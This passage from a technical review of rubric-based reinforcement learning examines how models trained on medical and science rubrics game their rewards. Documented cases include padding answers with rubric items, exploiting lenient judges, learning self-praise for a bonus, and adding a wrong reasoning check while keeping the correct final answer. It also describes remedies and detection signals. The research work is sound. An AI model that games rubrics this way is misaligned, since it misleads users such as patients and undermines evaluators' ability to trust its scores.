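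*Rubric Dropout* reports a wider gap between judges for Qwen3-8B, also trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-4o-mini's score for the model rose to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini withheld credit that Claude Sonnet gave on at most 3.1% of criteria, so nearly all of the gap came from GPT-4o-mini giving credit that Claude Sonnet withheld. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives more direct evidence of cause. Its researchers added a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and the model learned to exploit it in six of eight settings.

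A weak judge can still be useful. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 22.8 on HealthBench before training. Its score rose to 60.3 with the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge and to 66.2 with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Three kinds of judge error

To find out why the training judges gave false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each case that the panel unanimously rejected, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error recurred. The table illustrates them with the criterion "Concludes that a heart attack is excluded because two troponin tests three hours apart were normal".

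| Error | Answer that the judge wrongly accepts | What the answer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | "A normal troponin test rules out a heart attack." | The second test and the interval |
| Inferring content that the answer does not state | "Both troponin tests, three hours apart, were normal, so the patient can go home." | The conclusion about a heart attack |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | "Doctors repeat troponin after three hours to check for a heart attack." | This patient's results and any conclusion |

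Stronger judges make such errors too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that required a table row to include a study's title, an F-test and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted that a report used only information from 2019 to 2023 because the report stated that time frame, although some of its evidence was older.

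Mahmoud and colleagues also found cases where the judge credited the required claim without checking for the required reason. This error in effect turns a validity criterion into a presence criterion. Even if an expert wrote that the conclusion must rest on the two tests, the model earns the points for the conclusion alone.

Splitting compound criteria would prevent the first kind of error, but atomic criteria can separate a conclusion from its reason. To keep the two together, the designer needs a judge that checks the whole sentence.

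### How reliable is the panel?

The exploitation rate depends on the panel being right when it unanimously rejects a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this against about 3,200 expert verdicts in medicine and about 3,200 in science. In medicine, the panel's unanimous verdicts matched the experts' with a macro F1 of 0.805, compared with 0.802 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.763 for GPT-4o-mini. The science results were similar.

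The panel is therefore closer to the experts than the weak judge is, but hardly closer than the strong one. Where the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, experts might agree with either, so the exploitation rates of 15% to 28% are harder to interpret than the higher rates under GPT-4o-mini. The experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison does not show how well the panel grades answers from a model that has learned to satisfy a rubric.

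Requiring three rejections helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each one wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that an answer meets. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject the same criterion 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%.

Judges from different companies share many mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a classifier from a fourth company that returns probabilities instead of text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, measured against human labels, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent mistakes would have produced about 50%. Human raters had disagreed about many of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Even so, combining several judges'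 verdicts did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

### The same judges without the rubric

To examine the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without seeing it. Because the same three models produced both results, a weak grader can't explain the reversal.

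Leaving out ties, the majority verdicts with and without the rubric differed on 312 of 432 questions. On 304 of those, the trained model won with the rubric and the original won without it.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training, both on the RubricHub questions and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Change on RubricHub | Change on HealthBench |
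|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On RubricHub, the trained model improved only in completeness. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which is consistent with criterion stuffing, a behavior that a coverage score encourages.

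However, the rubric-free judges' prompt asked them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues found that one of their trained models won 20.7% of comparisons with the original model under this prompt and 88.6% under another. The 78.4% figure therefore depends partly on how much weight the prompt gives to brevity. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain as a stylistic preference.

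The four runs give a rough idea of how much the judge contributed to the decline in quality. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Switching to the strong judge removed over half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Some of the remaining decline may still come from the judge, since GPT-OSS-120B makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each condition, so chance differences between runs could also have affected these figures.

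### What the rubrics reward

A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 RubricHub questions by what the judge has to check. The table shows each kind's share of the weight and how often the medical model met criteria of that kind before and after training with the strong judge.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
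| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the first five kinds of criteria presence-based and the last two absence-based. Presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria carry 8.6%. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose by 14.9 points, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell by 2.0 points.

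Disclaimers improved most, by 34.9 points, while specific assertions improved by only 12.5. Some specific assertions would count as validity criteria under the definition used for the troponin example, so the share of presence criteria in that narrower sense is between 40.9% and 90.2%.

The balance of a rubric can't fully explain why the model's quality fell less on HealthBench, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges did not see them. The kind of question probably matters too, since the model's answers grew 1.7 times longer on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on RubricHub.

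Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same question at different points in training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with presence-based credit (−0.01), which suggests that longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims. But length, credit and the number of errors all rose during training, and quantities that rise over the same period will correlate even if none causes another. The researchers therefore describe this evidence as correlational.

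### Changing the reward

Retraining the model with a different reward is a better test of cause. Ryu and colleagues did this with the same original model, medical rubrics from RubricHub and the same rubric-free prompt. In the table, coverage is the rubric score GPT-5.4 gave, and the win rate comes from GPT-5.4's comparisons with the original model without the rubric.

| Training reward | Coverage | Win rate | Mean length in characters |
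|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Usual rubric score | 35.7 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria at every training step | 38.7 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Increasing the weight on absence-based criteria helped far less than it should have if their low weight were the main problem. Even with more weight, these criteria cover only the faults that their writer foresaw.

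The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Their weakness is probably that each produces a single pass-or-fail score for the whole answer. An answer with one false claim fails just as an answer with ten does, so the model gains nothing by cutting ten false claims to one.

The precision term instead measures the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. A sentence is necessary if it contributes enough towards meeting the criteria. Sentences that serve the same criterion divide the credit, so repetition earns little. The reward in the table is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision. An answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 gets 0.32, whereas a simple average would give it 0.5.

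Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave the verdicts in every run, so the improvement came from the reward rather than a better judge. Part of the improvement reflects brevity, which the rubric-free prompt also favors. The new model's answers were more complete than the original model's and about as accurate, while the usual rubric score had made answers clearly less accurate.

An answer can get worse without losing credit for the right result. In one math problem, a particle travels once around the unit circle, and the task is to find the work done on it by the force field $\mathbf{F} = -y\,\mathbf{i} + x\,\mathbf{j}$. After training on the usual rubric score, the model correctly calculates $2\pi$. It then adds a check in which it wrongly calls the field conservative, which would make the work zero, and ends by repeating $2\pi$. The answer would still get full credit on a criterion that requires only $2\pi$.

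How the points are combined may also matter, since *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that adding up points can lower appropriateness even when the criteria stay the same.

Training on a rubric sometimes improves a model's results in rubric-free comparisons. Li and colleagues raised their 14-billion-parameter model's score from 5.2 to 65.6 on ArenaHard V2, a chat test in which a language model compares whole answers. Their model started with no training in following instructions, so it had much more to gain than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already answer questions well. ArenaHard can also miss reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a model that had learned to praise itself had become worse at following instructions, but it scored 10.5 on ArenaHard, compared with 8.5 for a model trained without the bonus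 for self-praise.

### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running a panel of strong judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model's own probabilities:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it answer the question.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds the words of that answer while it can see the rubric.
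3. Remove the rubric and calculate the probability of the same words again.
4. Compare the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the words in a model's answer have a typical probability of 0.6 when the rubric is in the prompt and 0.4 when it isn't. If training raises the second figure to 0.5, the gap narrows because the model has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If the model instead learns habits that only satisfy a weak judge, its ordinary answers can become less like those it would write with the rubric, and the gap can widen again.

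In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap was narrowest at step 250, when the panel's score also peaked, so a developer could have stopped there and avoided the later decline. For the 32-billion-parameter model, using the gap to decide when to stop would have ended training 75 steps too early, but this would have barely lowered the panel's score.

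The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric because the gap uses the answer written with the rubric as the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until near the end of training, yet judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers.

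## Does adding up separate points cause the problem?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal they found to faults that the rubrics don't specify. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasizes another cause more, the weighted sum. If points from easy criteria can make up for a wrong decision, training will favor answers that collect the easy points. The paper tests this by keeping the wording of the criteria fixed and changing only how the verdicts are converted into a reward.

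### Why a sum favors easy criteria

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model's answer meets criterion $i$, and suppose all the weights are positive. Under the weighted sum, raising $p_i$ from 0 to 1 adds $w_i/\sum_k w_k$ to the expected score, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer contains. In a rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria, learning to remind every patient to drink water adds 0.05, the same as learning to judge correctly how urgently a patient needs care (triage). The model can already write the reminder, but it may not be able to do the clinical reasoning.

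Labeling the decision essential does little to change this. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model that omitting an essential criterion "invalidates the response". But with their weights, meeting two important criteria more than made up for missing an essential one.

This argument covers only which answers the reward favors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of training to study how a training algorithm responds to the reward. In the simplest case, the push towards an answer equals the answer's current probability multiplied by how far its reward is above the average. Suppose the model being trained gives a thorough answer with the wrong decision half the time and a fully correct answer 1% of the time. The thorough answer earns 0.5, the correct one earns 1, and all others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.26. The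 push towards the thorough answer is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, while the push towards the correct one is 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074, about 16 times weaker.

Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training this way for arbitrarily long. If the thorough answer scored zero, the average would be 0.01 and only the correct answer would gain from the update.

### Coverage rose and appropriateness fell

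*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, using the weighted sum as the reward. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which is what developers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that played no part in the training.

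Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the 4B model every 50 steps, much of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 of 300.

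In one test conversation, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two physician criteria apply. The first requires appropriate urgency without alarm, and a referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second requires the model either to find out the facts that determine whether this is an emergency or to explain what to do in each likely case. The baby's age matters because a fever in the first weeks of life can be an emergency. The trained model's 10,890-character response failed both.

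The fall in appropriateness is too consistent across judges to be an artifact of one judge, but its size depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points by the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as another physician did (an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.65). It was about 19 points by GPT-5.6-luna's verdicts and 8.2 points by those of Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge.

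Part of the problem may therefore lie with the judge. The share of physician criteria on which Doubao-lite passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards. Those answers may still have contained the right decision, but buried too deeply for the stricter judge to accept. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the medical comparisons it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%.

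### Editing answers before training

The researchers also tested the reward on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, making one change at a time and rescoring them. On a scale of 0 to 100, naming an item from the rubric without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer that named an extra rubric item but left out the key advice could therefore score about six points higher.

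Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test changed the reward by 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it. Paraphrasing an answer raised the reward by 1.1 points, so a change of about one point could come from rewording alone. Naming only the general topic lowered the reward by 0.4 points, so the reward favored specific items but not analysis of them.

### Criteria that must hold together

The remedy, called ProRubric, replaces the separate points with a few larger units called dimensions. A language model prepares these once for each question, before training:

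1. It sorts the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of the task. For triage, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.
3. It ends the description with a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole dimension, such as delaying urgent care.
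4. Each dimension receives the combined weight of its criteria.

During training, the judge gives one verdict per dimension. The reward is the share of the total weight in the dimensions that hold.

One training question comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, and ProRubric turns them into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | Fails if, for example, the answer |
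|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | mentions only harmless explanations |
| Expected tests | 36 | omits a CT scan of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

When the points are added up, an answer that fails one criterion with a weight of 10 can keep 223 of 233 points, or 96%. Under ProRubric, an answer that treats the accident as non-urgent can keep at most 174, or 75%. That is a larger loss, but points from the other dimensions can still make up for much of the failure to recognize the emergency.

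The grouping can also give a minor criterion too much weight. The emergency dimension fails if the answer doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking, so an answer that correctly sends the patient to hospital but omits this advice loses all 59 points.

### Why an isolated criterion earns little

Suppose a dimension $k$ carries weight $W_k$ out of a total $W$, and an answer meets each of its criteria independently of the others. The whole dimension holds only if every criterion does, so the expected score changes with $p_i$ at the rate

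$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i} p_j$$

The rubric with 20 equal criteria can be divided into four dimensions of five criteria, with each dimension worth 0.25. In one dimension, the model makes the right triage decision with probability 0.1 and meets each of the four easy criteria with probability 0.9. The rate is 0.25 × 0.9³ × 0.1 for an easy criterion and 0.25 × 0.9⁴ for the decision.

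| Criterion | Probability | Rate under the sum | Rate in the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each easy criterion | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Triage decision | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.164 |

Improving the decision now raises the score nine times as much as improving an easy criterion. Within a dimension, improving the criterion the model is least likely to meet always raises the score most, because the model is more likely to have met the others already.

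A weakness of the same formula is that a model that is bad at everything in a dimension gets almost no signal about what to improve first. If four criteria each have a 0.2 probability of being met, improving the fifth adds only 0.25 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0004, to the expected reward. Real criteria also aren't independent, since an answer that reaches the right diagnosis is more likely to recommend the right tests.

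Repeating the edits under the new rewards gives a partial check. The middle column keeps the original wording of the criteria and only adds the requirement that all the criteria in a group be met together.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysis | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

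Grouping removes the reward for naming an item, and ProRubric, which adds the failure clauses, gives the largest penalty for the needless test. But deleting the key advice still lowers the score only slightly. One likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the dimension, so deleting the advice couldn't lower their score on it.

### What changed when the criteria stayed the same

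The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with many versions of the reward. The table gives averages over three runs of each.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
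| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The worst of the three grouped runs scored 31.9, higher than the best weighted-sum run at 28.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The criteria kept the same wording, and the answers were only slightly shorter. This is good evidence that the weighted sum causes part of the decline.

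All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem to be necessary. When the judge gave partial credit, scoring each dimension from 0 to 3, appropriateness was about the same as with yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers therefore don't claim that a strict requirement is better. In every successful version, no criterion earns points on its own.

Merging everything into a single dimension also left appropriateness about the same, but it lowered coverage. In about two-thirds of cases, all eight answers to a question received the same reward, so the training algorithm had nothing to compare.

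Changing the weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged critical, gave no weight to duplicate or formatting criteria, and penalized needless tests. But in a rubric that started with 30 equally weighted criteria, one critical criterion would still carry only about 9% of the total.

Trimming very long answers didn't repair them. Making answers 42% shorter raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. The researchers conclude that length isn't the cause, which goes a little too far. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still do harm. In a separate comparison where both models had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's medical answers over those from the model trained on the sum in 83% of the comparisons it decided.

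Another control penalized the model for moving away from its untrained behavior. With a strong penalty, the weighted sum scored 49.3 on appropriateness but only 28.4 on coverage, because the model had learned little. The methods differed more under a milder penalty, with ProRubric scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum.

The researchers also trained the model to imitate example answers from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage about matched ProRubric's. So using a rubric to choose among six answers need not cause the damage that training directly on the score did. But imitation lowered the 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12.0 points, whereas ProRubric raised it by 7.1.

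### One score for the whole answer

Gunjal and colleagues call adding up separate verdicts explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score. In the experiment above, a single score from 1 to 10, with no groups or failure clauses, worked as well as ProRubric. On Qwen3-8B it reached 47.6 on appropriateness, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. A developer working on medical answers could therefore try this simpler change first, but a single score doesn't show which criteria the answer failed.

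A team at NAVER, a Korean internet company, compared the two methods while training a medical model with 31 billion parameters. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives these results after 200 steps:

| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, raw | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |
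| Positive training criteria met | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Explicit aggregation gets higher raw scores but lower adjusted scores on both measures, because its answers were about twice as long. The team suggests that a judge giving one score stops raising it once further details no longer change its overall assessment, whereas a sum keeps rising with each additional criterion the answer meets. The team chose implicit aggregation for its model.

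These results support the case against adding up separate points, but they can't show that appropriateness fell, because the length adjustment penalizes long answers whether or not they make the right decision. The effect of implicit aggregation on length also varied: it halved the length of answers in NAVER's experiment but shortened Qwen3-4B's by less than a tenth.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Structure to Validity* that the method of combining verdicts made little difference when the score wasn't used for training. They combined the same verdicts on finished answers in four ways and measured how often the better of two answers scored higher. This accuracy was 73% with an ordinary sum and changed by at most 1.67 percentage points with an unweighted hierarchy or a different weighting scheme.

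This doesn't contradict the training experiments. All four methods were weighted averages of some kind, so points from one criterion could always make up for points lost on another. The answers also came from models that had not trained on those scores. A sum may rank such answers quite well but still be a poor training target.

### The case for unspecified faults

Much of the decline remains when the aggregation changes. ProRubric's appropriateness score is 36.8, still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. Judges without a rubric also disagreed about whether ProRubric's medical answers were better than the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's in about two-thirds of the comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

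Added material still raises the reward under ProRubric, because the dimension scores are themselves added up. In a follow-up test, the researchers appended correct, relevant material that the user had not asked for. On 35 medical answers, this raised the reward by 41.4 points under the sum and by 48.8 under ProRubric. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that grouping discourages long answers. This may be because extra material can complete a dimension and earn all its points at once.

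Appropriateness also rose, from 26.0 to 34.2, when the researchers kept the sum but added one criterion to every rubric to cover the missing fault. That was almost as high as with grouping. The new criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It carried the same weight as an average dimension, which would be a fifth of the total in the car accident example.

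| Reward | Without the added criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The added criterion alone gained 8.2 points and ProRubric alone gained 10.8. Together they gained 17.1, almost the sum of the two. This suggests that they correct largely different faults and that neither explanation is complete. However, the added criterion nearly duplicates the physician criteria that measure appropriateness, so some gain was likely. The judge also applied the added criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed it and rated 52% of the failures unwarranted.

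ProRubric draws on both explanations. A failure clause adds a fault that the original rubric left out, so it changes what the rubric measures as well as how the points combine. Only the grouped original criteria and the single holistic score isolate the effect of aggregation.

Ryu and colleagues' combined reward for coverage and precision is further evidence for unspecified faults, since it improved the answers while still calculating coverage as a weighted sum. Compensation mattered here too, but between the coverage and precision scores. When the researchers replaced the harmonic mean of the two scores with a simple average, the model could make up for low coverage with high precision, and coverage fell from 32.5 to 26.2 while precision rose only from 53.2 to 55.3.

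### Why science behaves differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. It scored all four subjects, including medicine, on the same general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition, so the medical figures below differ from the earlier ones. The last two columns show how two edits changed the weighted-sum reward before training.

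| Subject | Appropriateness change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Name an item | Add unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In medicine, a model can gain points both by naming items and by adding real content. Science rubrics mostly don't reward naming alone. For example, one criterion requires the answer to derive the minimum energy for a reaction, not just mention it. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers. Appropriateness still fell, because the model could earn points by explaining more than the user had asked for.

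Changing only how the criteria were combined helped much less in science than in medicine. In science, grouping the original criteria or using one holistic score recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Rewriting each criterion in ProRubric's style without grouping didn't help much either, so the gain seems to depend on grouping and rewriting together. In dialogue, one holistic score did nearly as well as ProRubric.

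The judge models also disagreed about whether the science answers got worse overall. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 comparisons, apparently because that model's answers were more complete. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the comparisons it decided.

Writing fits the explanation least well. Added material raised its reward almost as much as it raised the medical reward, yet appropriateness improved. The researchers suggest that writing models may work new material into the text rather than append it, but they leave the question open. The science rubrics also differed in form, averaging 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other subjects had 27 to 32 positive ones. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

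### When separate points help

On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many findings, the model trained on the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. ProRubric's answers sometimes left out minor methods that a full survey should include. A sum suits this kind of task because each item has some value of its own.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives two more reasons to keep separate points. Early in training, when almost every answer is flawed, partial credit separates bad answers from nearly complete ones. Adding up many verdicts also averages out the judge's independent mistakes. If every verdict in a group must be positive, one mistake can fail the whole group. In ProRubric, the judge gives only one verdict per dimension, but that verdict covers more text and may be harder to get right.

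He et al.'s model scored 58.1 with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 with partial credit. They also tried averaging the two rewards and report an overall score of 55.7. But the three category scores they give for the averaged reward have a mean of only 52.8, so it is unclear whether averaging improved on partial credit.

Experiments by Shang and colleagues suggest when to give partial credit and when to reward only full success. They trained models on tasks with two requirements. If a model already met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard for the model, both rewards tended to work. If the model almost never meets both requirements, rewarding only full success gives it almost nothing to learn from, and they cite earlier work that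 began training with partial credit and later required full success.

ProRubric treats all the criteria in a dimension alike, although some matter only if others hold. For example, a correct dose is worth little if the drug is wrong. Other methods represent these dependencies directly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of the criteria, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* withholds the reward when an essential criterion fails.

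## How do examiners give credit after an earlier mistake?

In a multi-step calculation, one early slip can make every later number wrong, even if the student does everything else correctly. If the rubric requires a fixed value at each step, the student then loses points repeatedly for the same mistake. To avoid this, examination boards give separate marks for the method and the result, and tell examiners when to accept a correct calculation that starts from a wrong number.

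### Types of mark

Mathematics mark schemes label each mark with letters. *Notes and guidance* (2024), from the English examination board AQA, explains these labels for teachers. OCR (another English board), Cambridge International and the International Baccalaureate (IB) use much the same system.

| Mark | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Method (M) | A correct method that could lead to the right answer |
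| Accuracy (A) | The right result, following from a correct method |
| Independent (B) | A right fact, reason or result, whatever the method |
| Dependent method (M dep) | A further step, if the student has earned an earlier method mark |
| Follow-through (ft) | Correct work with a wrong result from an earlier step |

Science examiners usually call follow-through "error carried forward". Under Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, a student can earn marks this way if the later working is correct, "bearing in mind his or her earlier mistake".

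OCR's *J560/05 Mark Scheme* (2023), for a mathematics exam that pupils take at about 16, lets students keep method marks if their errors are purely numerical. It also makes each method mark a prerequisite for the accuracy mark that follows it, as do Cambridge International's *FAQs for IGCSE Mathematics 0580 0980*.

One of AQA's examples shows how a dependent mark works. The student has to form the expression 2x³, reach x³ = 3.375 and find x = 1.5. A student who writes only x³ = 3.375 and then answers 1.125 gets both method marks, because the second step implies the first. A student who writes x² = 3.375 gets nothing.

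### A calculation with one slip

Suppose a 12 N force pulls a 3 kg block from rest along a level floor, against 6 N of friction. The question asks for the block's acceleration, its speed after 4 m and its kinetic energy at that point. The net force is 6 N, so the right values are

$$a = \frac{12-6}{3} = 2.0\ \text{m/s}^2,\qquad v = \sqrt{2 \times 2.0 \times 4} = 4.0\ \text{m/s},\qquad E = \tfrac12 \times 3 \times 4.0^2 = 24\ \text{J}$$

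Each value carries one method mark and one accuracy mark. A candidate copies the 12 N as 15 N, gets an acceleration of 3.0 m/s², and does the rest correctly. In the table, M1 means the candidate earns the method mark, and A0 means they miss the accuracy mark.

| Step | Right value | Candidate's value | Without follow-through | With follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | M1 A0 | M1 A0 |
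| Speed | 4.0 m/s | 4.9 m/s | M1 A0 | M1 A1 |
| Kinetic energy | 24 J | 36 J | M1 A0 | M1 A1 |
| **Total** | | | **3 of 6** | **5 of 6** |

The total can differ even within one exam board. AQA's *A-level Physics 7408/3A Paper 3 Section A Mark scheme* (2023) treats a number copied wrongly from the question as an arithmetic error, which normally loses one mark, so the candidate would get 5. Under AQA's mathematics guidance, the same candidate would get 3, because only method marks are normally available after a misread.

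If the candidate had instead made a slip in the division, their score in an IB mathematics exam would depend on whether the question was split into parts. Under the IB's *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 TZ1 SL markscheme*, work that uses an error can earn no more accuracy marks in the same part of a question, but it can earn full marks in a later part. The candidate would get 3 marks if the question asked for all three values at once and 5 if it asked for them in parts (a), (b) and (c).

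This candidate has to use each result correctly in the next step, not just state it. That makes a score of 5 out of 6 for a wrong final answer less generous than the 0.9 for the long answer about the boiler, though the two may look similar.

### Formulas without a calculation

Another candidate writes F = ma, v² = 2as and E = ½mv², substitutes no numbers, and gives the answer as 24 J. If writing a formula is enough to earn its method mark, this candidate gets three method marks and the last accuracy mark, or 4 of 6. If the candidate must use the formula to earn the mark, the total is 0, because the last accuracy mark depends on the method marks.

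The exam boards' definitions of a method mark favor using a method over merely stating it. Pearson's *A level maths marking guidance FAQs* (2024) describes a method mark as being for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it". The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* (2019) gives substitution into a formula as an example of such an attempt.

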